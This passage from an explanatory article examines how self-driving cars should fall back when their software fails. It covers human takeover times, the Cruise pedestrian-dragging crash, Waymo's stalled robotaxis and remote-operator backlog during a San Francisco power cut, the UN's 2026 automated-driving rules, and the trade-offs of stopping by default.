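where M is the distance between the two policies' paths, α sets the strength of the penalty and δ keeps it finite. If α is 1 and δ is 0.1, an identical path costs 10 points, while a path at a distance of 1 costs about 0.9. If an unexpected change makes the first strategy unsafe, the second may still work. But the car must then recognise when to switch, and its fallback is another learned policy, which engineers cannot verify as easily as a simple stop.

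### How long a person needs

According to Exponent's review of research on drivers, most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. The review gives an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers who expect the hazard, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night.

These people were already driving. Someone taking over from software may first have to notice the request, look up, find the controls and work out what is happening, so the figures are a minimum for how long an unprepared person would need. At 30 m/s, a car covers 90 metres in three seconds, so it needs another fallback that keeps it safe for at least that long and continues if nobody responds.

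A remote operator can help only if the car waits. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their help before moving, even if that blocked traffic. He suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in the road may have encouraged Cruise's designers to clear the lane quickly.

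It is less certain that the operators would have prevented the dragging. Their video was slightly delayed, and Cruise first classified the crash based on their description of it as a "minor collision". If the car had waited, they would have had a chance to notice the trapped woman, but they would still have had to interpret what they saw.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, waiting for people became a problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 San Francisco homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets. Some switched on hazard lights and stopped before a junction, while others stopped in the middle of one, and human drivers had to swerve round them.

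Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars and reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

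Such a backlog can form quickly. If 40 operators each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 80 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last car in the queue will wait two and a half minutes for an operator. The same staff may be more than enough on an ordinary day, when cars request help at different times, but a power cut makes them request it all at once, so the human fallback suffers a common-cause failure.

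At a later city hearing, Waymo said the surge had also delayed its answers to a hotline for emergency crews, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The city and the company agreed that moving disabled robotaxis depended too much on those crews.

During the outage, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It also announced an update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). According to a press report republished by LexisNexis (2025), Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Reducing the checks should leave fewer cars stationary, but it also gives people fewer chances to correct a wrong decision. Judging by the 7,000 crossings, the cars seem to have usually coped, though Waymo did not say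 how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries are expected to consider for their own law. A country may adopt all or part of it, or give notice that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The second is UN Regulation 185, which would let participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

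The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a fallback should reach. This is more modest than the older engineering term, "minimal risk condition". Koopman criticises the older term because a car can meet its definition by coming to a stable stop, even if another choice would carry less risk.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a supplier to the car industry, describes two kinds of system. One relies on a person as its fallback and must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the system must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. The other is designed to work without such a person and must reach that condition by itself.

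The rules leave the manoeuvre largely to the manufacturer. They specify when a car must reach the condition, but not how or where it should end up, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples given range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space. An amendment from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), put a deceleration of 4 m/s² in an annex table that includes fallback to this condition, but this does not set a general limit for every such stop.

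In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed clearer guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). In SAE's reading, both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for. But in another proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location, or require a report of a failed fallback when a car stops somewhere unsafe or comes into conflict with others on the way. By that reading, Cruise's pull-over would not have counted as a failure to reach the condition, because the car eventually stopped. Other provisions might still have required a report of the injury.

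Manufacturers also have to justify their choices in a safety case and monitor their cars in service. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Developers can therefore choose different fallbacks for freeways and side streets, but assessors then have to ask how the car will select the right one.

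### Should a car stop by default?

Stopping is a good candidate for the default because a car can stop in its lane with much of its perception gone, and engineers can test its brakes without understanding its planner. A stationary car cannot run into anyone, and people have time to investigate. In October 2023, the pedestrian would not have been dragged if the car had stayed stopped.

Stopping transfers risk to other people, and the amount depends on where the car stops. A stationary car on a freeway can be deadly, as the two Tesla crashes of October 2025 showed, whatever caused those cars to stop. Axios warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis in a city could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. Stopping by default also doesn't help when the system's decision changes to needless braking.

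This objection is much stronger for a moving car than for one that has already stopped after hitting something. A car travelling at 30 m/s can first slow at 2 m/s² for three seconds while its software rechecks the scene. In that time it covers 81 metres and slows to 24 m/s, which cuts its kinetic energy by 36% and shortens its stopping distance at 6 m/s² from 75 to 48 metres. This is sensible only if the next 81 metres are likely to be clear. If an obstacle may be closer, the car has to brake harder.

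After a collision, a person may be trapped, and the car has little to gain by moving at once. The harms of moving and waiting can be weighed like those of missed and needless braking. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane while somebody checks, the probability that nobody is trapped must be above 99.99% before the car moves. Cruise's perception system could not support that confidence because most of the pedestrian was hidden from its lidar.

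A rule to stay put after any detected collision would need only a contact signal, without an estimate of which side was hit. But it would strand cars that had only brushed a traffic cone, and during a power cut an operator might take many minutes to release them. The company would need enough staff to handle the surge in requests for help, or people nearby who could inspect and move the cars.
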